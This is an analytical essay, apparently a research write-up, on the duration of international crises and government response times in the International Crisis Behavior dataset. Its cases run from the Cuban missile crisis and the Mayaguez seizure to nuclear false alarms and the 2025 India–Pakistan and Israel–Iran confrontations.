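| 19 October | The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, press Kennedy for an air attack. The advisers split into groups and write up the case for each course. |
| 20 October | Kennedy chooses the blockade and keeps an air strike in reserve. |
| 21 October | The general in charge of tactical air forces tells Kennedy that he cannot promise to destroy every missile. |
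| 22 October | Kennedy briefs leaders of Congress and announces the blockade on television. |

Near midnight on 18 October, Kennedy dictated a note for his own records saying that opinion had switched during the day from a strike to a blockade. The note is better evidence than later memoirs because he did not yet know how the crisis would end. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *A Short History of the Cuban Missile Crisis* likewise describes Kennedy as turning away from an attack only by 20 October. He called the blockade a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war.

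Robert Kennedy later wrote that the group would have chosen a much riskier course with only twenty-four hours to decide. As a participant, he had a reputation to protect, but the recordings of 16 October support his account, since an air strike was the leading option on that first day. Still, time may not have been the only thing that changed the president's mind. New information arrived during the week, and some of it, such as the general's doubts about destroying every missile, would have counted against a strike whenever it came.

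Waiting also made an air strike more dangerous each day, because Soviet crews were still building the sites. By 27 October the CIA judged that most of the medium-range missiles were ready to fire. The blockade could not remove missiles that were already in Cuba, but it postponed the choice between attacking them and accepting them. A BBC retrospective sixty years later explains the blockade as a way to gain time and negotiate.

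Kennedy used the last part of the week to prepare other governments. Sherman Kent and other senior CIA officers helped brief the leaders of Britain, France, West Germany and Canada, bringing the photographs with them. Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a copy of the speech an hour before Kennedy delivered it. The American public learned of the danger at 7 p.m. Eastern time on Monday 22 October, according to Prologue Magazine, the journal of the US National Archives. It was then 2 a.m. on 23 October in Moscow.

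### How long messages took

After the speech, the two governments had to bargain through slow communications. The worst delays came at the end, from 26 to 28 October, which the CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964) calls "The Long Weekend".

On 26 October a messenger delivered a private letter from Khrushchev to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. Embassy staff had to translate the long text, encrypt it and telegraph it in sections. The first section reached the State Department at about 6 p.m. Washington time and the last at about 9 p.m., so Kennedy's advisers did not have the complete letter until more than eleven hours after it was delivered. Khrushchev suggested in the letter, rather indirectly, that he could withdraw the weapons if the United States promised not to invade Cuba.

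Khrushchev made a second offer before Kennedy had answered the first. On 27 October Radio Moscow broadcast a letter in which he offered to remove "the means that you regard as offensive" (translation from *Cuban Missile Crisis*, JFK: The Last Speech) if the United States withdrew its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. News agency reports of the letter reached Washington that morning, while ExComm was meeting.

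The broadcast avoided the embassy, the encryption and the telegraph, but it was also public. Kennedy could have discussed the first letter without Turkey or any other ally knowing. Once the second was on the radio, any agreement about Turkey would look like a concession made under threat at an ally's expense.

Kennedy's reply, which addressed the terms of the first letter, left for Moscow at 8:05 p.m. on 27 October. The White House also gave it to the press so that Khrushchev would not have to wait for the diplomatic copy. That evening Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin privately that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey. Radio Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's acceptance at 9 a.m. Washington time on the 28th, about fourteen hours after Kennedy's reply was sent, including the extra hour from American clocks going back that night.

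Soviet diplomats had similar trouble. Dobrynin recalled in his memoirs that he sent his coded cables home through Western Union, the commercial telegraph company, and that a bicycle messenger collected them. Informal contacts could also be slow. On 26 October a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington opened a back channel through John Scali, a reporter for ABC News. Historians who have worked with Soviet files think the officer's report reached Khrushchev too late to affect that weekend's decisions.

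On 27 October, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. The same day, according to Global Zero's *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, the officers of a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear weapon believed that war had begun and prepared to launch it, until one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused his consent. Global Zero campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and the story rests on what crew members said decades later. They disagree about how close the submarine came to firing. Neither incident left time for an exchange of letters, since even the quickest exchange that weekend took more than half a day.

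American officials had proposed better communications between the nuclear powers in their disarmament plan of April 1962, and the crisis made this minor item urgent. In December 1962 the United States presented a paper on war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication, and the Soviet government accepted the idea of a direct link the following spring. The two governments signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the hotline opened on 30 August. It was a pair of teletype circuits, one by cable and one by radio. Officials preferred text because it left time for careful translation and because a leader speaking on the telephone might say something rash.

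A hotline would have made the last weekend safer, but it would hardly have shortened the crisis. The letter of 26 October was delayed by only about half a day, and the crisis lasted 35 days. Settling the long dispute that followed in November depended mainly on the consent of the Cuban government, which would not have been on the hotline.

### What kept the crisis open after 28 October

Khrushchev agreed in his broadcast to remove the missiles, but ExComm met again the next day and American ships continued the blockade. Kennedy had demanded the removal of all offensive weapons under international supervision, and the two governments still had to agree on which weapons counted as offensive and who would verify their removal.

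The plan for inspecting the withdrawal failed first. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a political study held by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the Soviet government agreed to withdraw its missiles and proposed United Nations inspection without consulting Cuba. Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, was furious and refused to admit inspectors. The Americans eventually had to check the missiles from ships and aircraft at sea, while Soviet sailors uncovered them on deck.

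The dispute over which weapons counted as offensive lasted longer. The Soviet Union had also sent Il-28 light bombers, which could carry nuclear bombs. Kennedy had mentioned them in his speech of 22 October and insisted that they go. Khrushchev resisted, and Castro regarded the aircraft as Cuba's. Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's deputy, spent most of November in Havana trying to persuade Castro. In mid-November Castro threatened to shoot down American reconnaissance planes. He gave way on the bombers on 19 November, and the next day Khrushchev told Kennedy that they would leave. Kennedy lifted the blockade the same day.

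Some historians leave these weeks out of the crisis. The Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes the difficult Soviet–American and Soviet–Cuban talks as "post-crisis" negotiations. That is reasonable if the crisis means the danger of nuclear war between the superpowers, which was much lower in November than on 27 October. But 20 November is the better end date under ICB's criterion, which is whether leaders still feared fighting more than they normally did. American bombers stayed on an exceptional state of alert until the middle of November, the blockade could still have led to clashes, and Castro was threatening to fire on American aircraft.

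The Soviet Union also had short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba that the Americans did not know about, and Mikoyan did not tell Castro until 22 November that Moscow would take them home. American crews removed the last Jupiter missiles from Turkey in April 1963, under the secret part of the bargain. By then neither government expected war over Cuba, so ICB's rules exclude the months spent carrying out the agreement.

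### Three governments on different clocks

The crisis began differently for each government. The table codes the events described above by Brecher and Wilkenfeld's rules, with the quarantine as the United States' major response and the trigger day as day 1. ICB's own coded values may differ, especially for the Soviet and Cuban responses.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Cuba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
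| Trigger | 16 October: photographs of the missile base | 22 October: Kennedy's speech | 22 October: signs of American preparations, then the speech |
| Major response | 20 October: decision to impose the quarantine | 23 October: rejection of the quarantine and a military alert | 22 October: mobilisation |
| Termination | 20 November | 20 November | 20 November |
| Response time | 5 days | 2 days | 1 day |
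| Trigger to termination | 36 days | 30 days | 30 days |

The American response time depends on the rule that a response dates from when it was formulated. It would be 7 days if the response were dated from the announcement of the quarantine, and 9 if it were dated from 24 October, when the navy began to enforce it. The Soviet figures are less certain. If the major response was the decision to withdraw the missiles, it came on day 7, and if Soviet leaders felt that the danger had passed once they announced that decision, their crisis also lasted only 7 days. The international crisis would still have lasted until 20 November, when the last government calmed down.

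The Soviet trigger is debatable too, but 22 October, or the 23rd by Moscow time, is the safer date. No single event before then obviously forced Khrushchev to decide within a limited time, and worrying about how the Americans would react if they found the missiles is different from facing a blockade. The argument for an earlier date is that the CIA's analysts concluded he changed his mind in September and early October about how the United States would probably respond to the missiles. If he already expected a military confrontation, his crisis might have started before Kennedy's, which would make the whole case start earlier.

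The Maryland study describes Castro's government as "in no way actively involved" during the main week, which is correct about the bargaining but wrong about military action. By 26 October Castro expected an invasion, had put the army on its highest alert and had announced that Cuba would fire on American aircraft in its airspace. He also wrote to Khrushchev that the Soviet Union should strike first with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded. He had almost no say in the settlement of 28 October, but he delayed its implementation for more than three weeks.

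### Was it a compressed crisis?

People often describe the missile crisis as compressed. The next table compares its length, under each way of counting, with the curve fitted earlier to two-sided ICB crises. The percentages are estimates from that curve.

| What is counted | Dates | Days elapsed | Crises that ended as soon or sooner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The last weekend | 26–28 October | 2 | less than 1% |
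| The public confrontation | 22–28 October | 6 | 2% |
| The "thirteen days" | 16–28 October | 12 | 7% |
| The ICB dates | 16 October–20 November | 35 | 28% |
| Until the last missiles left Turkey | 16 October 1962–24 April 1963 | 190 | 80% |

The crisis lasted 35 days in the ICB data, half the median of 70, but more than a quarter of crises were at least as short. If ICB counted both the first and last days, the crisis would have lasted 36 days, and 29 per cent of crises would have been at least as short. The popular count of thirteen days looks far more unusual, but it isn't comparable with ICB durations because it leaves out the crisis's slow ending, while ICB durations include the slow endings of other crises. The last weekend of the thirteen days was as long as the shortest crisis in the sample.

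Kennedy's speech split the thirteen days into two periods. He had about 154 hours between Bundy's briefing and the speech, and Khrushchev's acceptance came about 135 hours after it. More than half of the thirteen days therefore passed before the Soviet government knew it was in a confrontation.

"Compressed" fits the six days after Kennedy's speech, especially 27 October, when the two leaders were exchanging letters while their forces were already shooting. It does not fit the American deliberations of the week before, when Kennedy had time to consider an air strike, decide against it and prepare his allies, or the November negotiations, which lasted 23 days. Khrushchev had no such week to deliberate in private. His government put its forces on alert within a day of the speech, with American warships already moving into position around Cuba.

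## What were the shortest crises, and what was too short to be recorded?

One ICB crisis ended within an afternoon, and a few others lasted only days. Governments have also faced frightening episodes that lasted minutes, but the dataset doesn't include them.

### A lost airliner, 1973

On 21 February 1973 a Libyan Boeing 727 bound for Cairo lost its way in a sandstorm. According to History Answers' *On This Day*, the pilot suspected a navigation error at about 13:44 but did not tell Cairo air traffic control. The plane crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai, which Israel had occupied since 1967, and Israeli fighters shot it down. Aviation Safety Network gives the time as 14:11 and the death toll as 108 of the 113 people on board.

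The confrontation probably took less than half an hour. JTA's *Israel Downs Libyan Passenger Plane*, a news agency's first report, describes ground controllers calling the plane for 15 minutes before anyone ordered fighters up. An Israeli statement quoted in The Aviationist's *Airspace violations* (2010) adds seven minutes in which the fighters circled and signalled to the crew to land. The total is 22 minutes, though the 15-minute figure may be rough, since JTA's report also undercounted the dead, at 70.

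JTA's *Libyan Airliner May Have Been Spy Plane* cites a report in the Israeli army's weekly that Israeli officers feared the plane was photographing a secret warning post in Sinai. The officers also supposed that Egypt knew about the flight, because Egyptian anti-aircraft batteries had not fired at it.

Brecher and Wilkenfeld's codebook cites this case as its example of a crisis with no communications between the two states. Cairo's controllers could talk to the crew but not to the Israelis, and the crew apparently took the fighters for Egyptian ones. Diplomats were at work that week, but they moved more slowly. JTA's *U.S. Expresses Sympathy to Families* reports that President Anwar Sadat's security adviser was due in the United States the next day to see President Nixon, and that Nixon sent messages to Sadat and to the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, after the crash.

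The crisis lasted 0 or 1 days, depending on how the coders count a crisis that starts and ends on the same date. Libya had no time to perceive a crisis before it was over, so only Israel can have been in one. This would explain why the shortest crisis in Chiba and Johnson's sample, which leaves out one-sided cases, lasted two days.

The case is an odd one to include, because the dataset counts only the perceptions of a state's top leaders, and they may not have been involved. JTA's *Dayan* (1973) reports that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, told a press conference two days later that the military had made the decision under standing orders, and that civilian leaders, himself included, had no part in it. In the variable for the size of the deciding group, Brecher and Wilkenfeld restrict "decision maker" to political leaders and exclude military officers. If Dayan was telling the truth,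 the crisis was over before anyone who met that definition was involved. He had an obvious motive to say that the cabinet played no part, so a coder could reasonably discount his account.

A few days later Dayan renewed his call for a hotline between Israel and the Arab states, according to JTA's *Indications That Israel Wants to Close Episode of Airline Tragedy* (1973). A line between heads of government would hardly have helped if none of them was involved, but one between air traffic controllers might have. The anger lasted much longer than the crisis, and Qaddafi wanted revenge. Noema's *How An Egyptian Spy Stopped The Deadliest Terror Plot On Israel* describes how an Egyptian submarine set out that spring to sink the liner *Queen Elizabeth 2* on its voyage to Israel. Sadat heard of the mission and called the captain back. None of this lengthens the crisis under ICB's rules, because the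 Israeli government did not know it was in danger.

### Three days over a cargo ship, 1975

Khmer Rouge forces seized the *Mayaguez*, an American container ship, in the Gulf of Thailand on 12 May 1975, less than a month after taking power in Cambodia. President Gerald Ford heard of the seizure more than four hours after it happened. American forces recovered the crew on the morning of 15 May, Cambodian time, so the crisis lasted three days.

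Washington had no relations with the new government and struggled to find anyone to carry a message. China's representative in Washington refused to take one. American diplomats in Beijing then left copies with the Chinese foreign ministry and the Cambodian embassy, but the Chinese returned theirs. Phnom Penh gave its first answer in a radio broadcast as US Marines were landing on the island of Koh Tang, where they wrongly expected to find the crew. The broadcast said Cambodia would release the ship but did not mention the crew. The White House had no better channel than the press, so it replied with a public statement that military operations would stop once Cambodia agreed to release the crew.

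By then the Cambodians had sent the crew of about forty off on a fishing boat. An American destroyer picked them up, and fighting on the island continued for most of the day while the Marines withdrew. Forty-one American servicemen died in the operation to recover the crew.

Ford's supporters credited the use of force for the crew's release. That is plausible, because American aircraft had been sinking Cambodian boats for more than a day beforehand, but the Marine assault can't have been the cause if the order to free the crew came before the Marines landed. Negotiation did not end the crisis, since the two governments exchanged only one broadcast and one press statement, and the statement reached Cambodia too late to affect the outcome.

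The length of the crisis depended a good deal on what the captors chose to do. In January 1968 North Korea seized another American ship, the naval intelligence vessel *Pueblo*, and held its crew for eleven months.

### A war game, and a dogfight that was shorter than its crisis

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It ended on 11 November 1983. Many accounts date its start to 2 November, but more recent research dates it to 7 November. A Soviet crisis that began and ended with the exercise would therefore have lasted nine days by the earlier date or four by the later one.

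Able Archer 83 came at the end of Autumn Forge 83, a series of manoeuvres lasting months, one of which brought some 19,000 American troops to West Germany and the Netherlands (Air & Space Forces Magazine). Soviet leaders who feared a surprise attack could see real troops as well as simulated launch orders. In an interview published by the National Security Archive (2018), Viktor Yesin, then in the Soviet missile forces, recalls that his unit and others went on combat alert and that two of the most senior Soviet commanders constantly monitored the exercise, but says he never came close to launching.

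Nobody in Washington or Moscow discussed the danger while it lasted, because NATO governments did not know how worried Moscow was. Hewitt and Wilkenfeld (1999), in *One-Sided Crises in the International System*, expected crises like this to turn violent at a different rate from others, since the two sides do not share a view of what is likely to happen. Because of NATO's ignorance in 1983, nobody reassured the Soviet leaders, but nobody alarmed them further by preparing for war. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, saw signs of unusual Soviet activity but advised against raising the Western alert level. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018) also gives some credit to President Reagan, who had begun to suspect that Soviet talk of an American nuclear strike was more than propaganda and made a decision that may have prevented a grave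 miscalculation.

The exercise ended on schedule and no attack followed. It is less clear whether the fear ended too. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a nuclear attack since 1981, so even the normal level of fear in November 1983 was high. The National Security Archive also has a letter from September 1984 in which the head of the KGB, Viktor Chebrikov, still calls it the agency's "most important" task not to miss a real threat of nuclear attack. Some historians doubt that Soviet leaders ever expected an attack during the exercise. If they are right, there was no crisis.

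The shooting in the Gulf of Syrte clash of 19 August 1981 was even shorter. Two American fighters shot down two Libyan ones in about a minute. But the dispute behind it dated from 1973, when Libya claimed the gulf as its own waters. CIA's *SIG Discussion Paper on Gulf of Sidra*, a US government paper that uses the gulf's other name, reports that the United States stopped exercising in the claimed area in 1980, to avoid trouble during the Iran hostage crisis, and resumed in August 1981. Qaddafi had threatened to attack any American ship or aircraft that crossed his line, according to U.S. Naval Institute's *USN 2 Qaddafi 0*. The day before the clash, 70 Libyan interceptors approached American aircraft, according to The National Interest's *That Time Gaddafi Scrambled 70 Fighter Jets to Intercept U.S. Navy Aircraft* (2019).

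The ICB data treat Libya as the crisis actor and the United States as militarily involved but not a crisis actor. The crisis began before the dogfight. It lasts 19 days if we count from the announcement of the American exercise on 12 August and assume that Libyan alarm continued until the end of the month. Reagan was asleep in California during the clash, and his aides waited more than five hours to tell him.

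### India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran, in 2025

Version 16 of the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) dataset ends in 2021, so ICB has not yet published dates for the two short confrontations of 2025. The durations below are estimates made by applying ICB's rules to publicly known events.

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the Indus rivers, and closed the main land crossing. By 30 April a Pakistani minister had said publicly that he expected an Indian strike within 24 to 36 hours. The strike came a week later, in the early hours of 7 May, and lasted about 25 minutes. Both sides then attacked with drones, missiles and artillery until the afternoon of 10 May.

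News reports called the fighting between India and Pakistan a four-day conflict, and it lasted about 88 hours. Under ICB's rules, the crisis began on 22 April if the Indian government saw the killings as a threat that called for force. Otherwise it began a day later, with India's measures against Pakistan. Counting from 22 April, the crisis lasted 18 days if both governments' fears eased with the ceasefire on 10 May. It lasted about 38 days if their fears eased only when troops had largely returned to their earlier positions, which a senior Pakistani general said had nearly happened by 30 May.

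The two armies' heads of operations agreed over their direct telephone line, at about 3:35 p.m. Indian time on 10 May, to stop firing at 5 p.m. American officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had been calling both governments, and President Trump announced the ceasefire before either of them did. India insists that the two armies settled it between themselves, while Pakistan thanked Trump. These accounts are compatible, since outside pressure can persuade governments to talk directly, but nobody outside the two governments can say how much the pressure mattered.

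Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military commanders before dawn on 13 June 2025. Iran then called off talks with the United States planned for two days later in Oman. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the next day Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, after giving warning. Trump announced a ceasefire that evening, Washington time, and it took hold on 24 June. Israel and Iran did not negotiate directly; the United States dealt with Israel and reached Iran with Qatar's help.

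The crisis lasted 11 days from the attack to the ceasefire, but it may have begun earlier for Israel. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024 because Iran was moving towards a bomb. If coders took that as evidence that Israeli leaders already perceived a threat, a limited time to act and a likely war, the crisis would last about seven months. They would have to decide whether he was describing his fears at the time or justifying the war afterwards. The end date is also uncertain, because there was war in Iran again in 2026. A coder might conclude that the fear of war did not subside in June 2025, which would make the "twelve-day war" the opening of a much longer case.

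### Alarms that lasted minutes

Nuclear warning systems have produced false alarms far shorter than any of these crises. In the four best-known cases, the officers on duty had to judge within minutes whether missiles were coming.

| Date | What the screens showed | Cause | Time | Who judged it harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack | A training scenario running on the live American warning system | About 6 minutes | Officers at the US warning and command centres |
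| 3 June 1980 | Two missiles from submarines, then about two hundred | A faulty computer chip | A few minutes | Officers at the same centres |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles, one after another | Sunlight on high clouds, seen by a Soviet satellite | About 5 minutes to judge, some 20 to be sure | Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty |
| 25 January 1995 | One missile, possibly from an American submarine | A Norwegian research rocket | Less than the rocket's 24-minute flight | Russian officers, with President Boris Yeltsin consulted |

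During the 1979 alarm, American fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though without President Jimmy Carter on board. Officers then compared the display with raw satellite and radar data, found no missiles in the data and cancelled the alarm. During an alarm in June 1980, bomber crews started their engines. Displays in different command centres disagreed about the size of the supposed attack, which strongly suggested a machine fault. The same fault set off another alarm three days later.

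Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later described being told one night of an attack by more than two thousand missiles. He was about to phone the president when another call cancelled the warning, so Carter did not have to make a decision. Historians disagree about which of the alarms this was.

Petrov was on duty near Moscow shortly after midnight when a new satellite system reported a launch from the United States and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later gave several reasons, including that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. He had no proof until ground radars did not pick up any missiles when they should have. His decision became public only in the 1990s, and the story rests largely on his own account.

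The alarm over the Norwegian rocket went furthest up the chain of command. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. The rocket's path resembled that of a missile fired from a submarine to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Officers activated the briefcase that links the president to the nuclear forces, and Yeltsin conferred with his military chiefs until trackers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The next day he said he had used the briefcase for the first time. Some specialists doubt that he was ever close to a decision and suspect that the story suited him because he wanted to look in command during the war in Chechnya.

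### Why these cases are not in the data

ICB has no minimum length for a crisis. It includes the Libyan airliner incident as a crisis, though it lasted less than half an hour. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 are missing from the dataset because officers dealt with them before they reached the president or the Soviet leader.

This means the missing cases are mostly the shortest ones. Military staffs take minutes to check a warning and pass it upwards, so a danger that lasts three minutes is likely to be over before a president hears of it. The near-crisis data do not fill the gap, because they too depend on what leaders perceived, and the newspapers that Iakhnis and James searched could not have reported Petrov's decision in 1983.

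The missing events are also numerous. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the American alarms in 1980, counted 147 in eighteen months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. That is about 98 a year from one country's warning system, while Version 16 records about five crises a year in total. At that rate, the American alarms would outnumber all 512 crises in a little over five years, and including them in ICB would reduce the median crisis duration to minutes.

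There are good reasons to leave them out. Most of the 147 were trivial, and a broken chip reveals little about how governments treat each other, which is what ICB studies. ICB also requires disruptive interaction between adversaries, and in these four cases the supposed attacker had done nothing hostile.

That last reason is weaker than it looks. NATO did not attack anyone during Able Archer either, and ICB still lists the Soviet fear as a crisis. The Norwegian rocket was also a harmless event that one government briefly mistook for an attack, and in that case the president certainly knew about it. One could argue that the cases differ because Yeltsin never came to believe an attack was likely, whereas Soviet commanders kept their forces on alert for days during Able Archer. But belief takes time to form and leaves more evidence the longer it lasts. A coder working from memoirs and speeches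 will find a week of fear more easily than ten minutes of it, even if the ten minutes were more dangerous.

The airliner case also fits the rule poorly, because it is in the dataset even though, by Dayan's account, Israel's political leaders were no more involved than Carter was in 1979. Unlike in 1979, however, officers fired and 108 people died. If the Israeli pilots had recognised a lost passenger plane and led it to a runway, the 22-minute incident would probably not be in the ICB data. An event this short seems to be recorded only if a leader knew about it or it involved an act with consequences.

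### How the short crises ended

| Crisis | Triggering act | Crisis duration | Contact between the adversaries | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libyan airliner, 1973 | Less than half an hour | 0 or 1 day | None | The plane crashed |
| *Mayaguez*, 1975 | Seizure of a ship, probably within an hour | 3 days | Unanswered notes, then a broadcast and a press statement | Cambodia released the crew, under attack |
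| Able Archer, 1983 | Exercise of 4 to 9 days | 4 to 9 days | None about the danger | The exercise finished |
| Israel and Iran, 2025 | First wave of attacks, a few hours | 11 days (estimate) | Through the United States and Qatar | A ceasefire under American pressure |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | A shooting attack, less than an hour | 18 to 38 days (estimate) | Telephone line between the armies, American calls | A ceasefire between the armies |
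| Gulf of Syrte, 1981 | Naval exercise of several days | About 19 days (estimate) | Mostly public threats | The exercise finished and tempers cooled |

None of the three shortest crises ended through diplomacy. The airliner crisis and Able Archer ended because what leaders or officers feared had stopped, and Cambodia freed the *Mayaguez* crew before it could have read an American offer. Both confrontations of 2025 did end by agreement, and even the shorter one lasted 11 days, long enough for intermediaries to carry terms back and forth.

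Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and they were chosen for the table because they were short. A better test would count how many of the crises that began in the same way ended quickly. The *Pueblo* case suggests that many did not. The ship's seizure took a few hours, much like that of the *Mayaguez*, but the *Pueblo* crisis lasted more than a hundred times as long as the *Mayaguez* crisis.

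In the shortest crises, the danger passed without anyone having to give anything up. One ended when a plane that had flown over a secret base crashed, and another when a NATO exercise finished in November as planned. When one side still held something the other wanted, the crisis could not end on its own. North Korea had to release the crew of the *Pueblo*, and in 1968 the two governments took eleven months to agree on the wording of an apology.

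## How quickly have governments responded once a crisis began?

Governments can have very little time to decide at the start of a long crisis. North Korea held the crew of the *Pueblo* for eleven months, but President Lyndon Johnson called up air and naval reservists two days after the seizure. ICB's response-time variable, TRGRESRA, measures the time from a crisis's trigger to the state's major response. It counts the trigger day as day 1, so the American score is 3 if the call-up was the major response.

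### Which response the coders choose

Brecher and Wilkenfeld sort major responses into nine types, from inaction and verbal protest to violent military acts. Two of the types cover combinations of actions. In the Trieste crisis of 1953, for example, Yugoslavia protested to the United States and Britain, mobilised reservists and moved warships, and the coders treated all this as one response. When a government makes several responses on different days, the coders use the date of the one they judge most important.

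That judgement can change a response time from days to months. The trigger dates in the next table come from Brecher and Wilkenfeld. The responses and scores are estimates based on their rules, and ICB's coded values may differ.

| State | Trigger | Possible major response | Response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guinea | 22 November 1970: mercenaries invade from Portuguese Guinea | 22 November: fights back and appeals to the United Nations | 1 |
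| Britain | 30 June 1961: Kuwait asks for help against Iraq | 1 July: troops land in Kuwait | 2 |
| United States | 16 September 1970: reports of a Soviet submarine base in Cuba | 25 September: public warning to Moscow | 10 |
| Britain | 26 July 1956: Egypt nationalises the Suez Canal | 27 July: cabinet agrees to use force as a last resort | 2 |
| Britain | the same | 31 October: starts bombing Egypt | 98 |

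Coders date a response from the day leaders formulated it, which suggests 27 July for Suez. But the cabinet's agreement that day was conditional, and Britain spent the next three months negotiating, assembling an invasion force and then secretly planning the attack with France and Israel. A coder who thinks the attack best represents Britain's response would date the response to October.

Errors are also possible. The codebook's example of a response date is China's massive attack on India, which it dates to 23 January 1963. But the Chinese offensive began on 20 October 1962, and China declared a ceasefire a month later. If the data file contains the same date, China's response time is 95 days too long. The error may be only in the codebook, but it is worth checking the data file before calculating an average.

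### How the response times are distributed

Anyone can download the Version 16 actor file from the International Crisis Behavior Project and count how many states responded on the first day or within a week. Published figures for the percentage of states that responded this quickly are hard to find, either overall or by type of trigger, size of the deciding group or use of violence.

A response exactly seven days after the trigger scores 8, so "within a week" means a score of 8 or less. One event can also supply many rows. Germany's march into the Rhineland on 7 March 1936 put seven states in crisis, so counting rows would give it seven times the weight of a crisis with one actor.

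Most studies of government responses in ICB crises examine what governments did, not how quickly they did it. In *Trigger-Response Transitions in Foreign Policy Crises, 1929-1985*, Wilkenfeld (1991) examined whether states answer an adversary's act with a similar one, and whether the threat, domestic conditions or the balance of power makes them less likely to do so. According to *International Crisis Decisionmaking as a Two-Level Process*, which uses 895 ICB cases, democracies and other states behave much alike early in a crisis because the trigger strongly affects both.

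If states tend to answer violence with violence, a violent trigger should also bring a faster response. Soldiers under attack shoot back without waiting for a cabinet meeting, whereas a government can take a week to study a threatening speech. This is only a prediction, but researchers could test it with the actor file. They should use the type of trigger rather than the state's own violence, because ICB's variables for the latter cover the whole crisis, including what the state did after its major response.

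The size of the deciding group is harder to interpret. ICB counts the political leaders who helped formulate the major response, and classes one to four as small, five to ten as medium and more than ten as large. Syria had a small group in the Lebanese crisis of February 1978, and Sweden had a large one in 1952, after Soviet fighters shot down a Swedish Catalina flying boat. Kennedy's ExComm had more than a dozen regular members, but only about six were the president, vice-president or cabinet members, so a coder could reasonably enter it as medium.

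If small groups responded faster, the reason might be that they reach decisions more quickly. But a sudden emergency also leaves no time to assemble a large group, so the need for a fast response could be why the group was small. On 1 August 1914 the British cabinet refused to let Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, call out the fleet reserves. By his own account, he went back to his office and mobilised them anyway. ICB coders count the people who actually formulated the response, whatever the constitution prescribes, so they would have to decide whether Churchill was a group of one.

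A related variable, the level of communication, records the rank of the most senior person with main responsibility for a state's messages during the crisis. In May 1938 the heads of state handled these messages for Germany and Czechoslovakia, while Mauritania relied on its ambassador to the United Nations in a 1977 crisis. A higher rank ought to save time, because a president can make an offer on the spot and an ambassador usually has to ask for instructions. But the variable covers messages to allies and third parties as well as adversaries, so a president who contacted only allies would still get the top rank.

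*Timing is Everything* (Klinenberg, Berman and Klor, 2026) shows that counting in fixed intervals such as days or weeks can also weaken, exaggerate or even reverse the estimated reaction of one adversary to another. Suppose one army shells another every second morning, and the other always fires back the same afternoon. In daily data both sides fire on days 1, 3 and 5, and neither fires on days 2 and 4. A researcher who checks whether shelling today brings a reply tomorrow will conclude that shelling brings a quiet day, although every attack brought a reply within hours.

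### Time used and time available

Response time comes closer than crisis duration to measuring how long leaders had before they had to act. Most of a long crisis may consist of bargaining, waiting or withdrawing troops after leaders have made the most dangerous choice. The American government spent more than a month in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 but settled on the blockade on the fifth day.

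Still, TRGRESRA measures the time leaders took to respond, which is usually a lower limit on the time they had. The gap can be large when leaders want to act quickly. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024), written for a project supporting the US nuclear command, describes how quick escalation to violence may convince an adversary that a state is strong and determined, but may also make that state look like a poor partner for a settlement. A leader who cares more about looking strong may respond on the first day even without a deadline.

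Preparation also shortens response times. Britain could land troops in Kuwait a day after Kuwait formally asked for them because Iraq had claimed the country on 25 June and British forces were moving before the request. They had nearly a week to prepare, although Britain's score in the table is 2.

Leaders can also delay a response on purpose. In September 1970 President Richard Nixon was about to leave for Europe and, according to his adviser Henry Kissinger's memoirs, wanted to put off a confrontation over the Soviet submarine base in Cuba. A Pentagon spokesman then revealed details of the base, and the White House issued its warning that day. The ten days before the warning reflect Nixon's travel plans and a careless briefing more than how soon the base would have become dangerous.

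A single response time per state also leaves out every later decision. Kennedy's five-day response time ended before 27 October, when he had to decide within hours how to react to the loss of a U-2. Beardsley and colleagues divide the start of a crisis into the trigger, the defender's response and the challenger's counter-response. They studied whether each step was violent in 300 crises between 1963 and 2019, and suggest that these early stages may be the most volatile because neither side yet knows how the other will read its actions. Recording the date of the counter-response as well would add a useful second interval, because the challenger may have prepared its first move for months but has to improvise the next.

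### A deadline set by an adversary

Sometimes an adversary sets an explicit deadline. The best-known case predates the dataset, which begins in 1918. A Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and delivered an ultimatum in Belgrade at 6 p.m. on 23 July, giving Serbia 48 hours to accept.

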